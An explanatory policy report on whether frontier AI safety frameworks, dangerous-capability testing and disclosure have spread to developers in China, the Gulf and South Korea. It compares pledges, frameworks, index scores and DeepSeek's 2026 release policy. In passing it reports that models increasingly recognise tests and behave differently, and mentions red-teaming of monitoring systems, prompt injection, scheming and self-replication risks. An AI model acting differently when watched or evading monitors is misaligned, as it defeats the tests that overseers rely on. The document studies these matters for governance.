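# Do frontier AI safety practices spread to developers in China, the Gulf and other non-Western states?

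## What are frontier safety practices, and how can one tell that they have spread?

Frontier AI safety practices are the procedures by which developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models look for severe risks and try to limit them. These risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, help with large cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. A handful of American and British companies gave the practices their present form from 2023 onwards. Frontier AI also includes models close behind the leading ones, and developers in China, the Gulf, South Korea and elsewhere now build such models. The harm a model could do depends little on where its developer is based, so it matters whether these developers test for the same dangers and act on what they find.

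### The practices

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what threshold it acts, and what it then does. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of mass destruction. If a model reached it, the company would have to tighten its security and its controls on use. (Anthropic has since moved to version 3.1, according to METR's *Published company policies*.) METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. Ten were North American or British,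 the other two were Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and none was Chinese. The frameworks vary in content. All twelve companies promise safeguards on deployment, nine define capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

Developers need measurements to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help to cause severe harm or could act beyond human control. According to METR, Anthropic ran "uplift trials" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they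 are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, which makes such tests less reliable.

Red-teaming is less standardised. People or automated systems try to make a model misbehave, adapting their approach to that model. In one crowd-sourced exercise, participants succeeded more than 60,000 times at "prompt injection", which means giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that a model is safe, because the result depends heavily on the team's skill, time and access.

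Developers commonly report such results in a system card (or model card), a document published alongside a model. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that before it added safeguards, its research tool "deep research" was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer does the testing or checks it. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found new vulnerabilities.

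Staged release means giving access in steps, with checks in between. Naver's framework includes a version of this, in which the company responds to an identified risk by either limiting access to authorised users or delaying release until further safeguards are in place.

Several of these practices depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that offers a model only through its own online service can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters later or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter, so the developer loses these options once it has released the parameters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and called the safeguards for them immature.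 Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have undone the effect by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable. An open-weight developer must therefore rely almost entirely on what it does before publication. It can still stage a release by offering the model online first and the parameters later, but it cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them.

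### Five steps of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from signing a safety commitment to cancelling a launch on safety grounds. The scale below divides it into five steps, because evidence that a developer has taken one step is often weak evidence that it has taken the next.

| Step | Evidence that a developer has taken it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Its name on a public commitment, such as the one companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 | Whether anything followed |
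| Written framework | A published policy with named risks, thresholds and responses | Whether staff apply it |
| Testing | A description of methods, or confirmation from an outside tester | What the tests found |
| Published results | Scores and findings for a named model, in enough detail to criticise | Whether the findings affected the launch |
| Changed release decision | A delay, a restriction, an added safeguard or a cancellation that the developer ties to a test result | Whether commercial motives also played a part |

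Developers can adopt these practices in any order. A developer may test for years without writing a framework, or publish a framework without ever testing. It may also acknowledge a practice without adopting it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a November 2025 paper, cites Siddiqui and colleagues, who analysed over 40 American and Chinese policy documents and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged dangerous-capability testing but had not yet adopted it systematically.

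Only the fifth step bears directly on risk, and some developers have taken it. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards because their pre-launch tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. None of them cancelled a model for that reason. Even among the developers that pioneered these practices, a changed decision has usually meant a release with more safeguards.

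The Western starting point is modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments are qualified by phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to establish afterwards whether a company kept its word. The study graded documents, not conduct, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its score. Still, a newcomer that copied the median framework would be adopting a weak one. The law has begun to strengthen these commitments. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, and developers can use one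 to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

### Why practices travel

Political scientists call it diffusion when choices in one place make similar choices elsewhere more likely. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the field, Gilardi (2012) stresses that diffusion is a process and that convergence, in which policies grow more alike, is only one of its possible outcomes. Boxenbaum makes a similar correction for organisation theory in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, noting that many empirical researchers had come to treat similarity among organisations as a cause of diffusion, although the original theory treated it as a result.

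*Introduction*, by Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, opens a symposium on the spread of economic and political liberalism and distinguishes four mechanisms. Coercion is pressure from a powerful state or international body, as when the International Monetary Fund makes loans conditional on reform. In competition, governments adjust their policies to one another's because they want the same investment or customers. In learning, policymakers look at results abroad, such as whether smoking bans reduced smoking, and revise their expectations. In emulation, governments adopt a policy because it is seen as what a respectable country does, whatever its effects.

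Scholars dispute how much each of these explains. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summarizing a later book of case studies, found strong support for competition and emulation, but thought that fully rational learning requires more information than governments have. Gilardi gives more credit to learning, citing Meseguer, who found that governments were more likely to adopt market reforms when such reforms appeared to have produced more growth elsewhere.

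Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. After California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers met them to keep selling in a large market. Having paid to make cleaner cars, they had a reason to want the same rules at home. Gilardi describes a similar pattern in labour rights, which tend to be stronger in countries whose trading partners protect them well, though the effect is larger on laws than on their enforcement.

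Sociologists had described that gap between rule and conduct inside organisations decades earlier. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt formal policies and offices partly because society regards them as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the policies improve the work. Since following such rules to the letter can get in the way of the work, organisations let their practice diverge from their policies, which is known as decoupling. Safety frameworks are an obvious candidate for decoupling, because a developer can publish one, gain credit with customers and governments, and go on releasing models as before. This is as plausible in San Francisco as in Hangzhou, and it is the main reason to distinguish the five steps.

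In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another even as each tries to change. They named coercive pressure, mimetic pressure, which leads organisations to copy whoever seems successful when they are uncertain, and normative pressure, which comes from professions with shared training and standards. They drew much of their thinking from watching the New York television station WNET during deep budget cuts. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station depended on public money and so had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, while staff who moved between employers made those employers more alike.

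Applied to AI developers, these theories yield four channels.

State mandate is the closest to coercion, but in the diffusion literature coercion comes from abroad, whereas a Chinese developer answers first to Beijing. A home government's order therefore counts as diffusion only if the officials who wrote it were drawing on foreign practice. Market access covers what developers do to win or keep foreign customers, and it rests on competition and the California effect. It also covers cases where a foreign government attaches safety conditions to something a developer needs to buy, such as advanced chips, although a political scientist might well classify that as coercion. Scientific exchange combines learning with DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. Researchers read the same papers, attend the same workshops and come to share a view of what competent work includes. Imitation is another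 name for emulation, in which a developer copies the leading companies because they are the leaders. The channels overlap in practice. An engineer may learn a testing method at a conference, and a manager may approve it because a rival has published similar results.

### Telling diffusion from coincidence

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected that a paper comparing marriage customs across societies might be counting customs copied from a common source as independent cases. With AI safety, the more likely error is to mistake independent decisions for copying. Two developers whose models begin to give useful answers about pathogens may each decide to test for that, without either knowing of the other, because they face the same danger and have access to the same published science. Diffusion researchers call this kind of shared cause a common shock, and it can produce similar policies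 with no influence between the adopters.

Domestic traditions can also produce the same practices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how Beijing could require dangerous-capability evaluations by extending its current rules on generative AI, within the four-phase system it already uses to manage emergencies. Such a requirement would have Chinese legal roots and at least some foreign content, and an observer who saw only the finished rule could easily misjudge how much came from each.

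Four kinds of evidence help. None is decisive alone.

Timing is one kind of evidence. If a developer adopts a practice shortly after a foreign precedent, and before its own models are capable enough to need it, influence is the better explanation. But a developer a year behind the frontier will also face each danger about a year late, so a lag in adoption may reflect only a lag in capability.

Borrowed wording is stronger evidence, because people writing independently rarely choose the same phrases. In the extreme case in Gilardi's survey, Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela itself, which was on Mexico's list. But shared text does not always identify the source. METR offers example frameworks for developers to consult, and two companies that drew on the same example would have similar policies even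 if neither had read the other's. That would still be diffusion, but from METR rather than from one company to the other.

Named foreign partners, such as co-authors, outside testers or fellow members of a drafting group, show how a safety practice could have reached a developer. For example, the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a nominee from China, and the report's senior advisers included two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. G42, Naver and LG AI Research were among the companies that reviewed the text, but no major Chinese model developer was. Such contact shows that influence was possible, but it takes separate evidence to show that anyone changed a procedure as a result.

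The remaining test compares developers that are exposed to foreign influence with developers that are not. If the wish for foreign customers drives adoption, companies that sell abroad should adopt more of the practices than similar companies that serve only their home market. Gilardi reports a similar finding for ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard. Firms were more likely to be certified if their country traded heavily with countries where certification was common, but dependence on exports in general made no difference. Such studies can draw on data from many countries, and one well-known study that Gilardi discusses covered 182. Statistics will not settle much for frontier AI, because there are perhaps a few dozen frontier developers outside the West, and those that sell abroad also tend to be the largest and most capable, which gives them more reason to test in any case. The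 more realistic method is process tracing, which means following individual decisions closely enough to see what prompted them.

### *Anquan*, and the word "non-Western"

Comparison with China is harder because Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety (roughly, protection against accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against an adversary). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists fields that the word covers, including AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity. It proposes that engineers reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word that suggests guarding, for security. For now, translators have to choose between the two English words, and they do so inconsistently. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, issued by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in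 its title and "security" in its first principle.

*Anquan* also has a political sense. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project said that the Communist Party had mostly used AI *anquan* to mean ideological security, political stability and content control, but that official documents had recently begun to use the phrase in a sense closer to the Western concern with catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a compilation of public statements, found that experts in both countries shared several concrete technical worries, while the Chinese discussion also covered AI output that might "incite the subversion of state power". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's conception of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

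A Chinese developer that says it has tested a model for *anquan* may therefore have checked for bioweapons knowledge, resistance to hackers, forbidden political content, or all of these. Only tests for severe risks count as adoption on the scale above, so one has to look at what a developer tested rather than the word it used. English terms need the same caution. Cohere's framework largely covers matters such as malware and discriminatory output, and "AISI" has stood for both the British government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute, as it was later renamed.

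"Non-Western" is also a loose label, covering both democracies and authoritarian states. Japan, South Korea and India are usually counted as non-Western and hold competitive elections. China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies are authoritarian, but they differ greatly in wealth, technical capacity and relations with Washington. If Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates both publish frameworks and a Chinese company does not, the type of government cannot be the whole reason, and ties to American partners or customers would be a more promising explanation to investigate.

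## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Chinese developers have made two main sets of promises about frontier safety. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the international Seoul Commitments, which require each company to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. In December 2024, the same three and 14 other companies signed a less demanding domestic pledge. None of the three is known to have published the framework that the Seoul Commitments require. DeepSeek, which never joined the commitments, published one in December 2026.

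### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Under these commitments, a company promises to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. The company must also explain how it chose these thresholds and give specific examples. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that safeguards keep the remaining risk below that level. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

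This leaves much to the company's judgement. The company sets its own thresholds, though it should take advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government. It also decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. But outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists and appeared on time.

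Sixteen organisations initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others were not simply overlooked. The British government added more names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. The later signatories included two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, counted three Chinese signatories that spring.

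AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The record on Z.ai is inconsistent. In the winter edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no public framework at the company, but another sheet for the same edition recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. That entry may reflect what the company told the institute about an internal policy. The Seoul commitments call for a published framework, however, and the institute found none when it looked again in 2026. The same winter sheet lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories. Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would join in Paris.

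### The domestic pledge

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a close partner of the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, so the pledge covered far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments had. Two significant model developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are not on the list.

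The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. The Seoul text has eight, which follow a list of good practices.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources (VI) | A named head of safety and specialised teams (I) |
| Risk assessment | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Risk management throughout development and deployment (I) |
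| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) | "Realistic safety risk baselines", without a definition (I) |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Continue only if safeguards keep the risk below it; otherwise do not develop or deploy (IV) | No provision |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats (opening list) | Red-teaming before each release or update, and reliability tests in fields such as healthcare and law (II) |
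| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights (III and opening list) | Protection of data, defences against data poisoning, penetration tests of infrastructure (III, IV) |
| Open-weight release | No specific provision | "Appropriate safety measures" (I) |
| Disclosure | A published framework by a fixed date, and public reporting on how the company applies it (opening, VII) | Information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks; no framework and no date (V) |
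| Research | Priority for research on societal risks (opening list) | Research on new applications such as agents and robots (VI) |

AI Frontiers writes that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" Seoul. This is true of the clauses on staffing, red-teaming and transparency, but the alliance's version has no equivalent to the table's third and fourth rows, which are the core of the Seoul text. A baseline usually means a minimum level of protection, whereas a Seoul threshold is the most risk a company will accept. The alliance does not say what its baselines should measure or what follows if a model fails to meet one. A company could honour Commitment II by testing whether its model gives reliable medical and legal answers, without checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The six clauses do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Their closest reference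 to loss of control is the mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots in Commitment VI.

The Chinese text does go further in some places. It includes a promise about open-source releases, which matters because China's leading developers publish their model weights, and its provisions on data and infrastructure are more detailed.

Singer suggests, without direct evidence, that the red lines may be missing because Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Strict limits might have sent the wrong signal. DeepSeek has since written red lines into its own policy, so any official reluctance did not become a ban.

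The alliance's text very probably drew on the Seoul commitments. Singer found similar promises, and sometimes identical language, in both. For example, Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese companies promise to provide information about its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to use AI to address society's great challenges. CAICT, the think tank behind the Chinese pledge, asked the Chinese signatories to send it details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, it also referred them to two American safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk. The pledge does not require companies to write such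 a framework.

### The 2025 version and the first disclosures

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, presented a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* sets out the changes. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now includes a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, but the text does not specify which fields or scenarios. A new seventh commitment covers international exchange, including sharing experience of identifying and reducing risks.

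The drafters also removed the sixth commitment's passage on agents and robots, and with it the phrase about uncontrollable elements. The new text is stronger on misuse and, if anything, weaker on loss of control. The omission is odd, because speakers at the same conference raised both dangers. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that humans could lose the ability to predict and control systems that run their own training.

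Commentators disagree about whether DeepSeek took part in this second round. AI Frontiers wrote that the company was "conspicuously absent", which would be a worrying sign from China's best-known developer. The opposing account is that there was nothing to sign, because the "second round" was the alliance's plan for future work, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version. The remaining evidence favours the second account. Concordia AI found that the commitments' new website listed the original 17 companies, including DeepSeek, and five more. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also listed DeepSeek as a signatory to the July 2025 text. Neither source shows that the company signed the new version separately. Whether it did matters little, since neither version contains a threshold or a duty to stop.

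The disclosures are a better test of whether the companies kept their word. The website summarised 43 common practices signatories were using to carry out the original six commitments, based on information CAICT had been collecting since March. Concordia AI judged them "relatively generic" and found they revealed little about what any individual company did. They are evidence of some activity after the pledge, but a reader could not tell from them whether Alibaba, for example, had tested a given model for help with cyberattacks, or what it would have done with a bad result. The five companies that joined in 2025 also added little to the pledge's coverage of frontier AI. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and two cybersecurity companies, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

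### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the first Chinese document to include the elements missing from the pledge. It provides guidelines for developers of general-purpose models on how to identify risks, set thresholds, test against them, reduce the risks and organise responsibility for this work inside a company.

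The laboratory's technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies the framework to seven risks:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four are all forms or precursors of loss of control, to which the domestic pledge had devoted two words.

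For each risk, the developer considers where it will deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible. Knowledge of pathogens, for example, is less dangerous in a service with identity checks than in a model that anyone can download. The developer then compares the result with a yellow line, which is an early-warning indicator, and a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome. Below the yellow line, the developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, bases the scheme on what he calls the 45-degree law, the principle that safety should advance in step with capability, as on the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other.

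On paper this is close to what companies committed to in Seoul, but it doesn't bind any company. Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot license models, or inspect or fine developers. Its state backing gives it standing in Beijing but no authority over Alibaba or DeepSeek. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, praised the 45-degree law at the Shanghai conference, but that did not oblige developers to follow it. The laboratory can test other developers' models, and it tested 18 for the first technical report. If one had crossed a red line, the laboratory could have published the finding, but the developer would have decided whether to withdraw the model.

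The framework can still influence companies that choose to borrow from it, much as Western developers consult METR's examples. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026, and the framework itself has reached version 2.0.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and Western developers. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged these grades into a score on an American grade-point scale of 0 to 4.3.

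| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | Yes |
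| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. They received some credit for signing the commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference", and Z.ai and Alibaba gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities. That fits a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which matched published safety results to only 31 of 857 Chinese releases (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

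Some Western companies scored below Chinese ones. Mistral, a French company that signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, had no framework either and came last. Elon Musk's xAI had one but still failed overall, scoring below Z.ai and Alibaba. Its framework sets numerical thresholds for some risks, but the reviewers found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. The widest gap between adjacent companies in the table, 0.69 points, separates the three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) from Meta, which is also American.

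The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish companies that do little from companies that disclose little, especially when they report to their government and not to the public. To reduce this bias, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to regulation than to the companies' own initiative, and one called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The index's overall score also mixes severe risks with matters such as user privacy, whistleblowing and military contracts. One indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised and Z.ai's chief executive signed. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful.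 The absence of a published framework is firmer evidence than the scores because it doesn't depend on grading.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have meanwhile all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company that modelled its framework on today's American ones would take on less of the Seoul promise than if it had done so in 2024.

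### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

One Chinese company is known to have published a framework since the institute stopped collecting evidence. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of an internal policy on what it calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, based on how a new model compares with those already available.

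A model in tier L1 is less capable than the strongest open-weight model in the area concerned, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, meaning the leading models that developers offer only through controlled services. It needs an analysis against the company's red lines, further safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee. An L3 model matches or exceeds the frontier, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines and the company keeps a written record of it. DeepSeek will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

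TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk. A model that beat every downloadable rival at finding software flaws but knew little chemistry would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for chemical risks. The company also tests candidates for open release without its online service's filters, because people who download the weights will run them without those filters. Approval to offer a model on the website does not cover the release of its weights. These rules address the main difficulty of open-weight release, which is that it cannot be undone.

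DeepSeek had not promised to publish such a document, but it did so 22 months after the Seoul deadline that Zhipu had accepted. It has adopted thresholds and a planned response, and has promised not to release a model whose risks are too high. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) adds that the company has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Outsiders can check whether it does so at the next launch.

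Other parts are harder to check. Because the tiers are relative, the limit for L1 rises whenever any developer releases a stronger open model, so a DeepSeek model that needs the committee's approval one month might not need it the next. There is a case for this, since releasing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download one with the same capabilities. But if every open-weight developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The index's reviewers raised a similar objection to OpenAI's framework, which lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors do.

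Outsiders will also struggle to judge the L3 exception, because the record of the safety margin is internal. The committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites external experts only when it sees a need. Most Western frameworks have the same lack of independent oversight, according to the index. 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep to their own rules once safety conflicts with commercial interests (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

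The policy also shows that the Shanghai framework has had some effect despite having no legal force. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI, the framework's co-author, to assess one of its models, and the assessment appeared on 25 November, eight days before the policy. These ties make Concordia AI a likely channel for the ideas in DeepSeek's policy, but not a fully independent judge of how well the company applies them.

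## Do Chinese developers test for severe risks and publish the results?

Some Chinese developers test for severe risks and publish the results, and more have done so since the autumn of 2026, but published results for a named model are still uncommon. If DeepSeek keeps its promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, it will depart from the Chinese industry's usual practice. Most published results measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and far fewer show what it could do for an attacker who got past the refusals.

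### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. The figures in this table come from China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report.

| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
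|---|---|---|
| A safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure, such as a general account of how the company tests, but no result for a specific model.

The percentages depend on what counts as a release. The count averages about 95 releases per company, or one every three weeks for more than five years, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not exist until 2023. No company trains a new flagship at that rate, so the count very probably includes smaller versions, previews and specialised models. Tencent's Hy4, released after the count ended, shows how one series can add several releases. It has a preview, a flagship and a smaller "flash" model, and Tencent released the flagship's weights as a standard model, a compressed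 copy, and the base model before it was trained to follow instructions. A developer has little reason to repeat every biology test on a compressed copy.

Minor variants therefore lower the share, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. If only one release in four was a distinct model, and all 31 results belonged to distinct models, the share would rise to about 14%. If only one in ten was distinct, it would be 36%. The share would reach half only if there were just 62 distinct models, or about seven per company in almost six years.

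The starting date also makes the companies look worse, because no developer anywhere had a frontier safety policy in 2021 or 2022. However, the count covers safety results of any kind, so a score for offensive language could qualify even though it would not measure risks from pathogens or cyberattacks. The number of releases with published results on severe risks is therefore at most 31 and probably lower.

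The timing of the results is more telling because it does not depend on the total number of releases. Of the 31 releases with a result, 22 had none available at launch. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a safety report, which overstates how many had one at launch. A late report can still help researchers, and the developer may have run the tests before launch. But until the results are published, nobody outside the company can use them to decide whether to adopt the model or object to its release.

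### Testing without publishing

The 813 releases without a disclosure may include models that companies tested privately. Chinese developers also have other audiences for their results. In 2026 the think tank CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety and security assessments. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the tests were to take place in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. Chinese regulators also require security assessments of many public AI services, though these mostly cover content. A company that already reports to officials may see little benefit in explaining its methods to the public.

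Private testing could still matter a great deal if it changes what a company releases, even though outsiders cannot tell it from inaction.

No known study has counted Western releases in the same way, so there is no Western figure to compare directly with the 3.6%. A Western count would also include gaps. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. If SemiAnalysis had excluded Chinese companies' non-frontier models, many of the 857 releases would not have counted.

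The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which examines what leading companies reported about tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. For Anthropic, it records numerical results on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, even though the company's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk. Another entry lists scores on four public tests of biological and chemical knowledge, including BioLP-Bench, in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a text-only version of VCT, a test of practical problems in virology. The institute also recorded whether companies had run their final tests on the version of the model they released. This matters because further training can change a model's abilities and refusals.

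These modest disclosure standards give outsiders something to criticise, which most Chinese releases have not done, but meeting them does not make a company safe.

### What DeepSeek reported about R1

A refusal test gives a model harmful requests and counts how often it declines. A capability test measures what the model can do when it complies, such as finding a flaw in a program or correcting a failed experiment. A weak model might answer every question about pathogens without helping anyone, while a strong model that refuses almost every harmful request might still be dangerous once somebody finds a way round the refusals. Capability tests are especially important for open-weight models, because users can train these models to stop refusing.

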